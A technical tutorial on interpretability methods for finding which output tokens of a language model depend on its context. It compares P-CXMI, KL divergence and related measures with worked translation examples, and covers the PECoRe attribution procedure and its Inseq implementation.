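Suppose a model has to translate "Are they at the hotel?" into French, and the preceding sentence is about a group of actresses. The output begins "Sont-", and the model assigns these invented probabilities to the next token:

| Next token | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| ils | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| elles | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| any other | 0.10 | 0.08 |

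The next table applies the four main measures to "elles". P is a token's probability with context, and Q is its probability without context. Logarithms are natural, so the last two results are in nats.

| Measure | Formula | Result for "elles" | Value if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | P − Q | 0.60 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio | P / (P + Q) | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| P-CXMI | log (P / Q) | 1.39 | 0 |
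| KL divergence | sum over all tokens of P × log (P / Q) | 0.88 | 0 |

A P-CXMI of 1.39 means that the context made "elles" four times as probable. The KL divergence is the sum of three terms, 1.11 for "elles", −0.21 for "ils" and −0.02 for all other words, treated as a single token. Counting those words separately could only raise the total.

The probability difference gives little weight to improbable words. If the context raises the probability of a rare name from 0.001 to 0.05, the name becomes 50 times as likely, but the difference is only 0.049. A word that goes from 0.40 to 0.60 has a difference of 0.20, although it becomes only 1.5 times as likely.

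P-CXMI has the opposite weakness. A word whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 with context scores 2.30, more than "elles", even though the model would hardly ever write it with or without the context. This seldom matters when the model always writes its most probable token, because that token usually has a substantial probability with context. It matters more when the analyst has the model score a human-written text or a randomly sampled one.

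The likelihood ratio equals 1 / (1 + e^(−P-CXMI)), so it contains the same information as P-CXMI and always ranks tokens in the same order. However, it compresses large effects. A tenfold increase in probability gives 0.91 and a hundredfold increase gives 0.99. A threshold based on the average score may therefore select different tokens depending on the measure.

These three measures consider only the token that appears in the text. Suppose "ils" has a probability of 0.50 in both conditions, while "elles" falls from 0.45 to 0.05 and all other words together rise from 0.05 to 0.45. The three measures show no change, but the KL divergence is again about 0.88 because the context affects the probabilities of words the model did not write.

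KL divergence is never negative and does not depend on which token appears in the text, so it cannot show whether the context made that token more or less likely. In the original example, it would be 0.88 even if the model had written "ils", whose P-CXMI is −1.76. It also depends on the order of the two distributions, and is 0.98 if the one without context comes first. Some studies instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is the same in either order and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. In the example it is 0.21.

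KL divergence is also the average P-CXMI of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities with context. Since KL divergence is never negative, tokens sampled from the model with context have a positive P-CXMI on average whenever the context changes the predictions, even if the context is irrelevant. A small positive average on a model's own output is therefore not evidence that the context was useful. On human translations the average can be negative, so a positive value is better evidence that the context helped.

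Large divergences can fall on words that carry little content. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that punctuation, formatting marks, "the" and openers such as "So" and "Let" often accounted for much of the total divergence between two contexts. In *Visual-OPSD* (2026), where the context included visual information, examples showed high divergence on numbers, places and objects and almost none on function words. One difference is that the first study added up contributions, which favored frequent words, while the second looked at individual positions.

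Ignoring function words in response would be a mistake, since "elles" is one. *Which Tokens Need Context?* (2026) found that context had the largest effect on function words in human translations between German and English and from English into Hindi. It measured this using only the alignment between source and translated words, without model predictions. For most purposes, the analyst can use KL divergence to find positions where the prediction changed and P-CXMI to see whether the context made the word that the model wrote more likely. When Sarti and colleagues compared the measures with human annotations, KL divergence did at least as well as those based on a single token.

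### Setting the threshold

Sarti and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores within each example. They label a token context-sensitive if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean, or more than two when they want only the clearest cases.

Suppose the tokens of "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?" have P-CXMI scores of 0.30, 0.02, 1.39, 0.01, 0.00, 0.05 and 0.01. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the thresholds are about 0.73 and 1.20. Only "elles" passes the thresholds, although the context also made "Sont" about a third more probable.

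A threshold of this kind is relative, and it limits how many tokens can pass. In any set of numbers, fewer than half can lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, and fewer than a fifth can lie more than two above it. In a text of five tokens or fewer, no token can pass the two-deviation threshold. If a model copies its whole answer from a document, most of the tokens may depend on the document, but the procedure can label only a minority of them. An output that barely depends on the context will usually still contain a few tokens that stand out from the rest.

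A fixed threshold avoids both problems, but its value has to be chosen. One option is to calibrate it on examples with a known answer, as Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) did to detect plagiarism in *Beyond Representational Similarity*. They measured how much more probable a suspicious document became when a language model was also given a possible source, and chose the threshold on separate validation data. On 6,791 pairs of scientific documents, the method had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.97.

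Another way to set a threshold is to measure the effect of a change that should hardly matter. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) used KL divergence to compare a model's predictions when the same text appeared under different speaker roles, such as the user's and the assistant's. As a baseline, it also measured the divergence caused by changing one word in an introductory sentence, for example from "the hospital's record" to "the school's record", using 32 such word pairs. An analyst can make similar trivial edits to a context and set the threshold above, say, 95% of the resulting scores.

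### Context that repeats what the model knows

A model can base its answer on the context and still get a low P-CXMI score. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of France without any document, and 0.97 with a page that states the fact. P-CXMI is log(0.97 / 0.95), or 0.02 nats. Even if the page had made the model certain, the score would have been only 0.05.

The analyst should therefore record the probability without context along with the score. If that probability is already near 1, P-CXMI can barely rise, so a low score is inconclusive rather than negative. A low score can also mean that the model was uncertain without the context and remained uncertain with it. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) separates the two cases using the gap between the two most probable tokens. When the predictions with and without context agree, its method treats the context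 as unnecessary at that step if the gap is wide, but not if it is narrow.

Editing the context can show whether the model is sensitive to it. If an edited page names Lyon as the capital and the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.97 to 0.10, the model's prediction depends on what the page contains. But this shows only that a contradictory page can override parametric knowledge. The original page and the model's parametric knowledge both supported "Paris", and either would have been enough, so there may be no fact about which one the answer came from.

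When two retrieved pages contain the same fact, removing only one can understate its influence, because the model can still get the fact from the other. Redundant words cause the same problem in ablation. The analyst should therefore also remove both pages at once.

### Answers revealed by the forced prefix

Forced decoding gives the model all the earlier tokens of the output, which may contain the information the analyst removed. Suppose the model translates "They have arrived" as "Elles sont arrivées". The ending "-es" marks the feminine plural, so "arrivées" depends on the actresses as much as "elles" does. But when the model scores "arrivées" without context, it has already received "elles", which reveals the gender. The probability of "arrivées" might be 0.90 with context and 0.89 without, which gives a P-CXMI of 0.01.

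A similar problem can occur during training. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how a model that always receives the correct beginning of an answer can learn to predict the easy later tokens from that beginning without learning to make the difficult first decision.

The effect is more serious in long outputs. A model may first quote a document ("Revenue fell by 12%") and then draw a conclusion ("so the company missed its target"). If the forced prefix includes the quotation, the conclusion may have almost the same probability with and without the document. An analyst who looked only at the conclusion would decide that the document had not influenced it.

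The P-CXMI scores of the tokens add up exactly to the log ratio for the entire text. If "elles" scores 1.39, "arrivées" scores 0.01 and "sont" scores 0, the sentence scores 1.40. The forced prefix affects only how this total is divided among the tokens. Most of it goes to the first token that reveals the information, which would be "arrivées" in "Arrivées ce matin, elles…". Differences in token probability do not add up to the difference for the entire text.

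A context-sensitive token is best understood as the place where information from the context first enters the output. To test whether a later conclusion depends on the context, one can add up the scores from the start of the output, or have the model answer again without the context and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

### What else changes when the context is removed

Removing a document also shortens the input, shifts the position of everything after it and may leave a heading with nothing underneath. It can change what the instructions mean. If the prompt asks for an answer "according to the document below" and there is no document, the most sensible response is to point this out. That makes the forced answer improbable from its first word, whether or not the model lacks the facts.

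A partial remedy is to phrase the instructions so that they make sense with and without the context, for example "Answer the question, using any documents provided". The analyst can also let the model answer freely without the context and read the result. If that answer mentions a missing document or uses a different format, the token scores near the start of the forced answer are unreliable.

Vamvas and Sennrich faced a milder version of this problem when they deleted phrases from source sentences. They deleted only complete grammatical units, but some of the shortened sentences were still ungrammatical, so they had to assume that the model's probabilities would be reliable anyway. They never deleted words from the text being scored, because its probability would then also reflect how awkward it had become.

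### Choosing what to compare with

As a baseline, the analyst can delete the context, replace it with irrelevant text, or change a single fact in it and keep everything else.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main weakness | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | Everything the context adds, including length and format | The remaining prompt may be unnatural | To search an output for possible dependence |
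| Irrelevant text of similar length | The effect of this content compared with other content | The replacement may distract the model | To check that the content matters |
| The same text with one fact changed | The effect of that fact | Requires careful editing, and the new fact may conflict with parametric knowledge | To test a specific claim or a redundant context |

The choice of baseline can greatly affect the score. With the context about the actresses, "elles" had a probability of 0.80, and without it 0.20. Suppose the probability is 0.22 after an unrelated sentence about the weather and 0.03 after a sentence in which actors replace the actresses. The log ratio is then 1.39 for deletion, 1.29 for irrelevant text and 3.28 for the edited context. The last figure is highest because the edited sentence favours "ils". It lowers the log probability of "elles" by 1.90 nats compared with no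 context, and the score adds this to the 1.39 nats from the original context. The size of a score is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states the baseline.

Irrelevant text is a useful baseline because language models tend to repeat whatever is in their input. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that a token receives a higher logit if it has already appeared in the prompt, even if it was chosen at random, an effect called contextual entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found the same effect for whole sentences. In one test, the context was a true but irrelevant statement, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. Averaged over six models, including the statement in the context raised the log-probability of each of its tokens in the answer by about 2.0 nats, making each token roughly 7.5 times as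 probable.

A positive P-CXMI may therefore mean only that the context contains the word. To rule this out, the irrelevant text should contain the word too. If a passage that uses "elles" to refer to some other people raises the pronoun's probability from 0.20 to 0.35, the word's presence accounts for 0.56 of the 1.39 nats. The remaining 0.83 nats are better evidence that the model linked the pronoun to the actresses.

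Guo and colleagues tested their plagiarism measure on 300 pairs of documents. They kept 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the source passages that the suspicious document had reused, and replaced the rest with irrelevant news passages of the same length. In all three models they tested, the copied parts of the document became steadily more predictable as more of the source remained, while the original parts hardly changed. Because the length of the source stayed the same, the increase must have come from its content.

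The study also tested pairs of news articles about the same event, where neither article should count as a copy of the other. The classifier reported copying in two of 1,600 pairs (0.125%). However, another 6,400 such pairs were available for training, so the raw scores might separate copying from a shared topic less cleanly than the classifier did.

Edited contexts work best when a small change alters the meaning but little else. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) studied verbs like "must", which can express an obligation ("you must leave") or an inference ("you must be tired"). It placed the same sentence after two contexts that called for different senses and compared the verb's probability in each. Both inputs are complete, natural texts, so a missing document doesn't distort either result. But the comparison shows only which context makes the verb more likely, not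 whether either context raises or lowers its probability relative to no context.

A natural order is to first search for context-dependent tokens by deleting context, which requires no new text. The next step is to measure those tokens again with several irrelevant passages in place of the context, and the last is to edit the facts that seem to matter. If a token's score is high with deletion but close to zero with irrelevant text, the model was probably reacting to the length or format of the input.

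### Tokens, answers and corpora

Token scores help the analyst find the words that depend on the context before tracing them to their source. They are less suited to deciding whether a whole answer depends on the context. One can add up the P-CXMI scores, but the total tends to grow with the length of the answer. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but can hide an important word. If only "elles" depends on the context in a text of 50 tokens, its 1.39 nats become an average of 0.03. Guo and colleagues therefore also consider averaging only the highest-scoring tokens, which suits documents that borrow a few passages. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) adds up Jensen–Shannon divergences over the answer, and removes one sentence of the context at a time to find the most influential one.

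These totals describe one answer, whereas *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a context changes the distribution over all possible answers to a question. Its "persuasion score" is the KL divergence between the distributions with and without the context. The average of this score over many contexts is the question's "susceptibility", which is high if the model's answer is easy to change. Susceptibility helps predict whether a model will follow its documents or rely on parametric knowledge.

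No one can list all possible answers, so Du and colleagues used the distribution of the answer's first token. This is a reasonable shortcut for questions with one-word answers, but not if most answers start with "The". They checked the measure on 122 types of question with a model of 6.9 billion parameters. In 59% of the types, when the questions were open, contexts that made the model give the answer they contained had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that left its answer unchanged. For yes–no questions, this was true in only 34% of the types. So a persuasion score shows that the distribution changed, but is a poor guide to whether the model changed its answer.

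The most direct measure at this level is to let the model answer with and without the context and compare the answers, which avoids the problem of the forced prefix. When Sarti and colleagues tested a translation model on French pronouns, 83% of its translations had the right pronoun with context. This included 58% that were right only with context and 25% that were right without it too. However, this method misses any change too small to alter the answer.

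Fernandes and colleagues compared the two approaches by correlating each sentence's CXMI with whether the model preferred the correct translation only when it had the context. The correlations were about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for the consistent translation of French words. These are modest, so a high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on the other.

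Corpus-level measures suit questions about a model or a type of context rather than a particular output. Fernandes and colleagues used CXMI to find out how many preceding sentences a translation model benefits from. When they trained on the smaller dataset, the first sentence of context brought the largest gain, and further sentences added little or reduced the total. Context in the target language helped slightly more than context in the source language. Because CXMI is an average, a context that helps with pronouns but harms word choice may have a CXMI near zero.

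CXMI is also hard to compare between models. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) relies mainly on its sign, because models of different designs learn different probability distributions. A model that predicts poorly without context has more room to improve, so a high CXMI may reflect this weakness rather than better use of the context. The paper also compares a model's translation quality when it is given the correct context and when it is given a random one. This difference is easier to interpret because both conditions use the same model.

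For a single feature of the context, such as the gender of the people it mentions, mutual information is a more specific measure. It is the amount by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose half the contexts are about women and half about men, and a model writes "elles" in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the pronoun from 0.69 to 0.50 nats, so the mutual information is 0.19 nats. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) used this measure to compare the influence of an earlier pronoun with that of cultural stereotypes about the person described. Mutual information must be calculated over many examples and can't be used to assess any one of them, but it allows comparisons between features that have no common scale.

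## Tracing context-dependent words to their cues

After finding which words of an output depend on the context, an analyst still has to find which parts of the context they depend on. Sarti and colleagues do both with PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. PECoRe first searches for context-sensitive tokens, as described in the previous section. It then uses contrastive attribution to trace each one to its contextual cues, the context tokens that led the model to predict it.

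In most earlier tests of attribution methods on language models, researchers chose which token to explain, such as "has" after "A report about the Impressionists", because they knew from grammar what the explanation should be. PECoRe's first step instead selects tokens by how much the model's predictions change when the context is removed.

### From "elles" to "actresses"

Suppose a model has translated "The actresses have arrived." and now translates "Are they at the hotel?" as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?" Using the invented probabilities from the previous section, "elles" has a probability of 0.80 and "ils" 0.12 when the model has the first sentence as context. Without it, "elles" has 0.20 and "ils" 0.70. The KL divergence at this position is 0.88. If the divergence is close to zero everywhere else, the first step labels only "elles" as context-sensitive.

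The second step then has four parts:

1. Remove the first sentence, force the model to begin with "Sont-", and record its most probable next token. This token, "ils", is the foil.
2. Choose the score to explain, which Sarti and colleagues call the attribution target. It can be the difference between two probabilities or the KL divergence between the predictions with and without context.
3. Attribute this score to all input tokens, and discard the results for everything except the context.
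4. Keep the context tokens whose attribution exceeds a threshold, and pair each of them with "elles".

Forcing the beginning is necessary because the model would otherwise order the words differently.

Suppose the attributions for "The actresses have arrived." are 0.02, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.05 for the words and 0.01 for the full stop. The mean is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so a threshold of one standard deviation above the mean is about 0.27. Only "actresses" exceeds it, so the method pairs "actresses" with "elles". With only five tokens in the context, none could exceed a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean.

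The user has to make five main choices. The table shows what Sarti and colleagues chose when they searched unannotated translations, and the defaults in Inseq, an open-source library that includes a version of PECoRe.

| Choice | Sarti and colleagues | Inseq default |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of context sensitivity | KL divergence | KL divergence |
| Threshold for context-sensitive tokens | 2 standard deviations above the mean | 1 standard deviation |
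| Score to explain | KL divergence | probability of the target |
| Attribution method | gradient norm | saliency, a gradient method |
| Threshold for cues | 2 standard deviations above the mean | 1 standard deviation |

The third row matters most. By default, Inseq compares two inputs in the first step but explains the target without a foil in the second. Users who want a contrastive explanation have to request one and check which run of the model supplies the foil's probability.

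### How the foil can drop out

PECoRe involves two runs of the model, one with the context and one without. Sarti and colleagues define the score to explain as a function of both runs, and state that the second probability comes from the run without context. For the example, the probability difference would then be

D = P(elles, with context) − P(ils, without context)

A gradient method asks how D changes when the embedding of a context token changes slightly. But the run without context does not contain that token, so nothing that happens to its embedding can affect the second probability. If e(c) is the embedding of context token c, then

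∂D / ∂e(c) = ∂P(elles, with context) / ∂e(c) − 0

The attributions for the context are exactly those of single-output attribution, and they would be the same if the foil were "ils", "walking" or any other token. Erasure has the same problem, because deleting a word from the context cannot change a run that never included that word. Tokens in the current sentence occur in both runs, so their attributions can still depend on the foil, but PECoRe discards those attributions.

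The paper's experiments use a slightly different formula, which subtracts the probability of the *same* token without context. This does not help, because the subtracted term is still constant with respect to the context.

The remedy is to use the run without context only to choose the foil, and to compute both probabilities in the run with context:

D = P(elles, with context) − P(ils, with context)

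Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) state this explicitly for MIRAGE, their adaptation of PECoRe to retrieved documents, in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The original PECoRe paper does not discuss the problem. Its Appendix B calls an attribution method "target-dependent" if explaining any two different scores produces different attributions, and lists gradient methods as an example. But subtracting a constant changes the score without changing its gradient, so gradient methods do not strictly satisfy this definition, and the definition does not rule out losing the foil.

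To see what the user loses, suppose that strengthening the word "actresses" raises the logit of "elles" at a rate of 1 and leaves all other logits unchanged, while strengthening "have", which only signals a plural, raises the logits of both "elles" and "ils" at a rate of 1. The probability of "elles" then rises at a rate of 0.80 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.16 for "actresses" and 0.80 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.064 for "have". The table compares these results with those for other scores, with all words except the two pronouns treated as a single token.

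| Score to explain | "actresses" | "have" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(elles) with context | 0.16 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| P(elles) with context − P(ils) without context | 0.16 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| P(elles) − P(ils), both with context | 0.26 | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| Logit difference, both with context | 1 | 0 | – |
| KL divergence | 0.41 | 0.09 | 4.6 |

The first two rows are identical. Computing both probabilities with context puts more weight on "actresses", and only the logit difference removes "have" completely. "Have" makes a plural pronoun more likely but doesn't favor either gender.

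### Why KL divergence behaves differently

KL divergence also uses a run without context, but it does not collapse in this way. Write P(v) for the probability of vocabulary token v with context and Q(v) for its probability without. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to a context token is

Σ over v of log [ P(v) / Q(v) ] × ∂P(v) / ∂e(c)

Another term vanishes because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero. Q(v) is still a constant, but here it is part of the factor that multiplies the gradient rather than a separate added term. Each vocabulary token's gradient is weighted by its P-CXMI.

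In the example, the weights are 1.39 for "elles", −1.76 for "ils" and −0.22 for all other words. The KL divergence contrasts the tokens that the context made more likely with those it made less likely, so "ils" becomes the main foil without the user specifying it. This is convenient when the user has no alternative in mind. But if the context shifted probability among dozens of words, the attribution explains the whole shift rather than the choice between two pronouns.

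When the context doesn't change the predictions, all the weights are zero and so are the attributions. Single-output attribution could still assign high scores to context tokens.

The other measures from the previous section lack this property. P-CXMI is log P − log Q for a single token, so its gradient with respect to the context is the gradient of log P. The likelihood ratio multiplies every context token's gradient by the same positive number, so the tokens' ranking does not change. A measure that works well for finding context-sensitive tokens can therefore be a poor choice of score to explain.

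Inseq's code largely avoids the problem. When the user supplies only a foil, its contrastive functions compute the foil's probability with the same context as the target's. If the user chooses KL divergence as the score to explain, the program stops with an error unless the user has explicitly set it to use the contrasting input, which here is the input without context.

The code changes in Inseq's *treescope visualization for attribute_context* (2024) show that the library's built-in version of PECoRe switches to the run without context for its comparison if the score is KL divergence or if the model's preferred token is the same in both runs. The second condition covers cases like "Paris", where a document raises the probability of an answer that was already the model's first choice. The switch is needed there because comparing "Paris" with itself in a single run would give zero for every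 input token. But if the user chose a probability difference, the result is the same as single-output attribution, even though it is called contrastive.

A simple check is to replace the foil with an unrelated token and repeat the attribution. If the context tokens keep exactly the same scores, the foil had no effect.

The paper's formulas do not specify which run supplied the foil's probability in its experiments with probability differences. This ambiguity does not affect the cases from unannotated text, because they used KL divergence.

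### Three translation models

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on translation from English into French, where the preceding sentences often determine the right pronoun or word sense. They used two sizes of OpusMT, which translates between one pair of languages, and mBART-50, which translates from English into many. They trained each model further on 242,000 examples with up to four preceding sentences, and then on 11,000 examples of pronouns that refer back to an earlier noun. The models translated the preceding sentences as well as the current one, so the context included both the English sentences and the model's own French translations of them.

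The test data came from two collections with human annotations:

- SCAT+ contains 250 film and television subtitles with pronouns such as "it" and "they". Sarti and colleagues selected them from 1,000 examples, because many of the originals had faulty labels or no guaranteed cue in the preceding sentences. In one, the label for "it" had landed on the word "hit".
- DiscEval-MT contains 400 examples written for testing translation systems. Some concern pronouns, and others concern words with several senses. "Hand me that bow", for instance, requires "arc" after a sentence about shooting and "ruban" after one about wrapping a gift. Two annotators marked the cues and agreed on 97% of them for pronouns and 90% for word senses.

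In the next table, the first two figures in each cell are the percentages of translations with the right word before and after the additional training. The figure in brackets is the percentage that the trained model got right only with context.

| Model | SCAT+ pronouns | DiscEval-MT pronouns | DiscEval-MT word senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpusMT Small | 14 → 81 (59) | 40 → 60 (24) | 29 → 36 (7) |
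| OpusMT Large | 16 → 83 (58) | 41 → 68 (31) | 31 → 38 (10) |
| mBART-50 | 26 → 82 (55) | 42 → 62 (32) | 25 → 30 (7) |

The figures for mBART-50 are uncertain because an appendix gives its initial accuracy on SCAT+ as 52% instead of 26%, and its later results on DiscEval-MT pronouns also differ slightly.

OpusMT Large needed the context for about 70% of its correct pronouns on SCAT+, but for only about a quarter of its correct word senses. In the other cases, the right answer was usually one the model favors by default, such as a masculine pronoun or a word's most common meaning. Sarti and colleagues therefore also evaluated the examples that needed context separately. Fewer than 40 of these are word-sense examples, so the word-sense results on this subset are less certain. The accuracy measure also accepts only the annotated word, so it may count an acceptable synonym as a mistake.

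### Finding the right tokens

Sarti and colleagues scored the first step by comparing the tokens it selected with those the annotators had marked. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected tokens that were marked) and recall (the share of marked tokens that were selected). Because most tokens are not context-sensitive, they used a macro-averaged version, which gives the two classes, marked and unmarked, equal weight.

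Suppose annotators mark only "elles" among the seven tokens of "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?", and the method selects "Sont" and "elles". The F1 score is 0.67 for the marked token and 0.91 for the unmarked ones, for an average of 0.79. A method that selected nothing would still get 0.46, so scores need to be compared with a baseline. Sarti and colleagues used a baseline that selected tokens at random, at the rate context-sensitive tokens occur in each dataset.

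The box plots show F1 scores for individual sentences but no averages, so the size of the differences between the measures is hard to state. The ranking of the measures is clearer. The likelihood ratio and P-CXMI agreed well with the annotators on examples that needed context, but less well on the full datasets, especially for word senses. This is expected, because the full datasets include many words that the model would have got right without context. KL divergence did at least as well as both measures.

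The weakest measure was relative context saliency, which divides the summed contrastive gradient norms of all context tokens by the total for the whole input. Sarti and colleagues conclude that heavy overall reliance on the context does not reliably identify context-sensitive tokens.

Two features of the formula may also help explain the weak result. First, it attributes the target's probability with context minus its probability without context, so the gradient for context tokens is the same as in single-output attribution. The numerator therefore reflects how sensitive the prediction is to the context, whether or not the context changed it. Second, gradient norms are never negative and cannot cancel, so their sum tends to grow with the number of context tokens. A long, mostly irrelevant context could receive a large share of the total.

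Some of PECoRe's apparent errors in the first step were correct detections. French has a formal and an informal "you", and a translator has to keep to the form used in the preceding dialogue. PECoRe often identified "vous", "votre" or "toi" as context-sensitive, but these counted as mistakes because the annotators had marked only pronouns whose gender depended on the context. So low precision may reflect incomplete annotations as much as a poor measure.

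Sarti and colleagues also used an automatic word aligner to transfer the labels from human translations to the models' own translations. This avoids running the models on unfamiliar text, but the aligner can put a label on the wrong word.

### Finding the right cues, and chaining the steps

For the second step, Sarti and colleagues first gave each method the tokens that the annotators had marked, so that errors in finding those tokens could not affect the result. They compared four ways of scoring the context:

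- gradient norms for a difference between probabilities;
- gradient norms for the KL divergence;
- the average attention weight over all parts of the model;
- the weight from the single attention head, one of several parallel parts of an attention block, that agreed best with the annotators on each dataset.

The last option gives an optimistic estimate, because nobody knows in advance which head will do best on new data. Attention weights also stay the same whichever token the analyst wants to explain, so they cannot show why the model predicted one token rather than another.

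The researchers then ran the two steps in sequence, tracing the tokens that KL divergence had selected. Agreement with the annotators fell, more for pronouns than for word senses. Pronouns also appeared most often in the models' training data. Tests that start from known tokens may therefore overstate how well a method works when it has to find those tokens first. Agreement fell most for the best attention head. The two gradient methods held up best overall, though their results varied a lot from sentence to sentence.

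Any procedure that chains these two steps will miss some pairs of tokens and cues. If the first step finds 80% of the context-sensitive tokens and the second finds 70% of the cues for each of them, the procedure recovers 56% of the pairs. False positives in the first step also produce false pairs, since the second step will normally assign cues to each wrongly selected token.

All four methods identified cues more easily in models that used only the English context, but those models did not rely on context more often. For OpusMT Large on SCAT+, 41% of translations were right only with context when the model used English context alone, compared with 58% when it used both languages. With both languages, the methods have more text to search, and the English noun and its French translation can carry the same information. The lower agreement for this version may therefore come partly from a harder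 attribution task, and does not necessarily mean that the model used the context less well.

### A carriage and a clock time

Sarti and colleagues then applied both steps to Flores-101, a collection of short Wikipedia passages without annotated cues. In one passage, a mob of market women forces "the terrified King and Madam Elizabeth" back to Paris, and the next sentence begins "In a carriage, they traveled back to Paris". OpusMT Large correctly translated "they" as "ils" when given this sentence alone, since French uses "ils" for a group that includes a man. When also given the preceding sentence, it wrongly translated "they" as "elles".

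PECoRe selected "elles" and traced it to the market women. The model seems to have linked "they" to the wrong group, so the context turned a correct translation into an incorrect one. This diagnosis is plausible, but gradient norms have no sign, so they do not show whether the phrase made the feminine pronoun more or less likely. "Madame" and "foule" (crowd) in the French context are also feminine, and either could have contributed.

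One could test the diagnosis by replacing the market women with market men in both languages. If the model then wrote "ils", the mention of women probably determined its original choice of pronoun. The paper does not report such a test.

The second case is a sports report that gives the starting time as "10:00 am" in its first sentence and mentions a "26-00 win against Zambia" in the next. mBART-50 translated the score as "26" without context and as "26:00" with it. PECoRe traced the colon format to the clock time in the preceding text. Both translations are wrong, but the context changed the kind of error. A test set for pronouns and ambiguous words would not have revealed this, which is the main argument for using the model's predictions to choose what to examine. Replacing "10:00 am" with "ten in the morning" would test whether the colon in the translation depends on the format of the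 time.

Other errors began in the model's translation of the context. In a passage about the Sámi, mBART-50 translated "reindeer husbandry" as the farming of "renards" (foxes), then repeated "renards" in the next sentence. When it translated that next sentence without the context, it correctly wrote "rennes" (reindeer). The first mistake cued the second, so the fix would be to correct the earlier translation, not to make the model ignore its context.

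In one case, context led mBART-50 to translate "goods" as the masculine "biens" instead of the feminine "marchandises", which changed the word for "taxed" from "taxées" to "taxés". PECoRe labelled "biens" as context-sensitive but not "taxés", because the forced prefix already included "biens", which determined the gender of "taxés".

### What agreement with people leaves open

The carriage sentence illustrates a limit of the F1 scores. An annotator asked for the proper cue would mark the King and Madam Elizabeth. PECoRe's answer, the market women, would then count as an error even if it described the model's behaviour perfectly. A low plausibility score alone therefore does not show whether the attribution method failed, the model used its context badly, or the annotators missed something.

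A high score is not conclusive either. If "actresses" is the only noun in the context, a method that always favoured nouns would agree with the annotators even if the word had no effect on the model's output. Sarti and colleagues claim only to measure plausibility, and avoid the term "faithfulness" because researchers use it in different ways. Their evaluation supports using PECoRe to find pairs worth investigating, but checking whether a cue changed the output requires editing the context, as in the tests suggested above.

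### PECoRe in Inseq

Inseq's `attribute-context` command implements a generalised version of the procedure. The user supplies a model, the context and the current input. The command generates the output, or uses one the user provides, and carries out both steps. It can save the results and display the selected tokens with their cues.

The program's standard example has the context "George was sick yesterday." and the input "His colleagues asked him to come". GPT-2 continued with "to the hospital. He said he was fine". The program labelled "hospital" as context-sensitive because its KL divergence of 0.548 was above the threshold of 0.428. It traced the word to "sick", which scored 0.516, above a threshold of 0.460. The example explicitly specifies a probability difference, but the printed result did not show the foil, so a reader could not tell whether "hospital" was being compared with "office",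 "party" or something else.

An update in August 2024 fixed this by saving the foil with each result. The update also gave Inseq a new visual display and replaced GPT-2 in the example with SmolLM-135M, a newer model of similar size. A web demo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers settings for several types of model and exports the corresponding code.

Users who choose P-CXMI instead of KL divergence have to reverse the sign of the scores before selecting tokens, because Inseq's function has the same misplaced minus sign as the formula Sarti and colleagues published. The function also uses base-2 logarithms, so "elles" would score −2.

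The procedure also works on decoder-only models, the type behind most current chatbots, which process the prompt and the answer as one text. Sarti and colleagues illustrate this with Zephyr 7B Beta, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. In one example, the context was a shop's refund policy, and a customer wanted to return an item bought two months earlier. The model refused, and PECoRe traced the word "unfortunately" in its reply to the policy's 30-day limit.

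Another example is harder to interpret. The context described a fictional church built in 1877 and included an instruction to answer in a few words. Asked for the church's age, the model replied that it was 143 years old and added the year of construction. PECoRe traced the year in the answer to the year in the context, as expected, but traced the age to the instruction about length. The date is the obvious source for the age, and a threshold of two standard deviations may have hidden its contribution. Inseq saves the scores of all context tokens, so a user can check whether an expected cue narrowly missed the threshold.

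These few examples show that the procedure runs on chat models, but not how often it identifies the correct cues. The models are also small by current standards.

In chat prompts, the context usually sits inside a larger template, between a system instruction and the user's question. Inseq therefore accepts a separate version of the prompt for the run without context, so the user can remove a document but keep the markers around it. The user can also specify the foil for each context-sensitive token. For reasoning models, part of the generated text can serve as the context, such as the chain of thought before an answer. The program then looks for words in the answer that depend on the reasoning and traces them to particular steps.

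## Attributing answers to retrieved documents

A RAG system usually puts several documents in the model's input, and a reader may want to know which of them, if any, the model used to produce a particular sentence of the answer. This is a different question from whether a document supports the sentence. Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1987, and one of the documents gives that date. The document supports the sentence even if the model recalled the date from its training without using the document. If the document instead gave 1978 and the model swapped the digits, the document influenced the sentence without supporting it.

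*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "corroborative" attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, from "contributive" attribution, which looks for sources that caused the model to make it. A reader checking a fact needs a supporting source, but a developer investigating why the system gave a wrong date needs the source that influenced the answer.

### Why a citation may show neither

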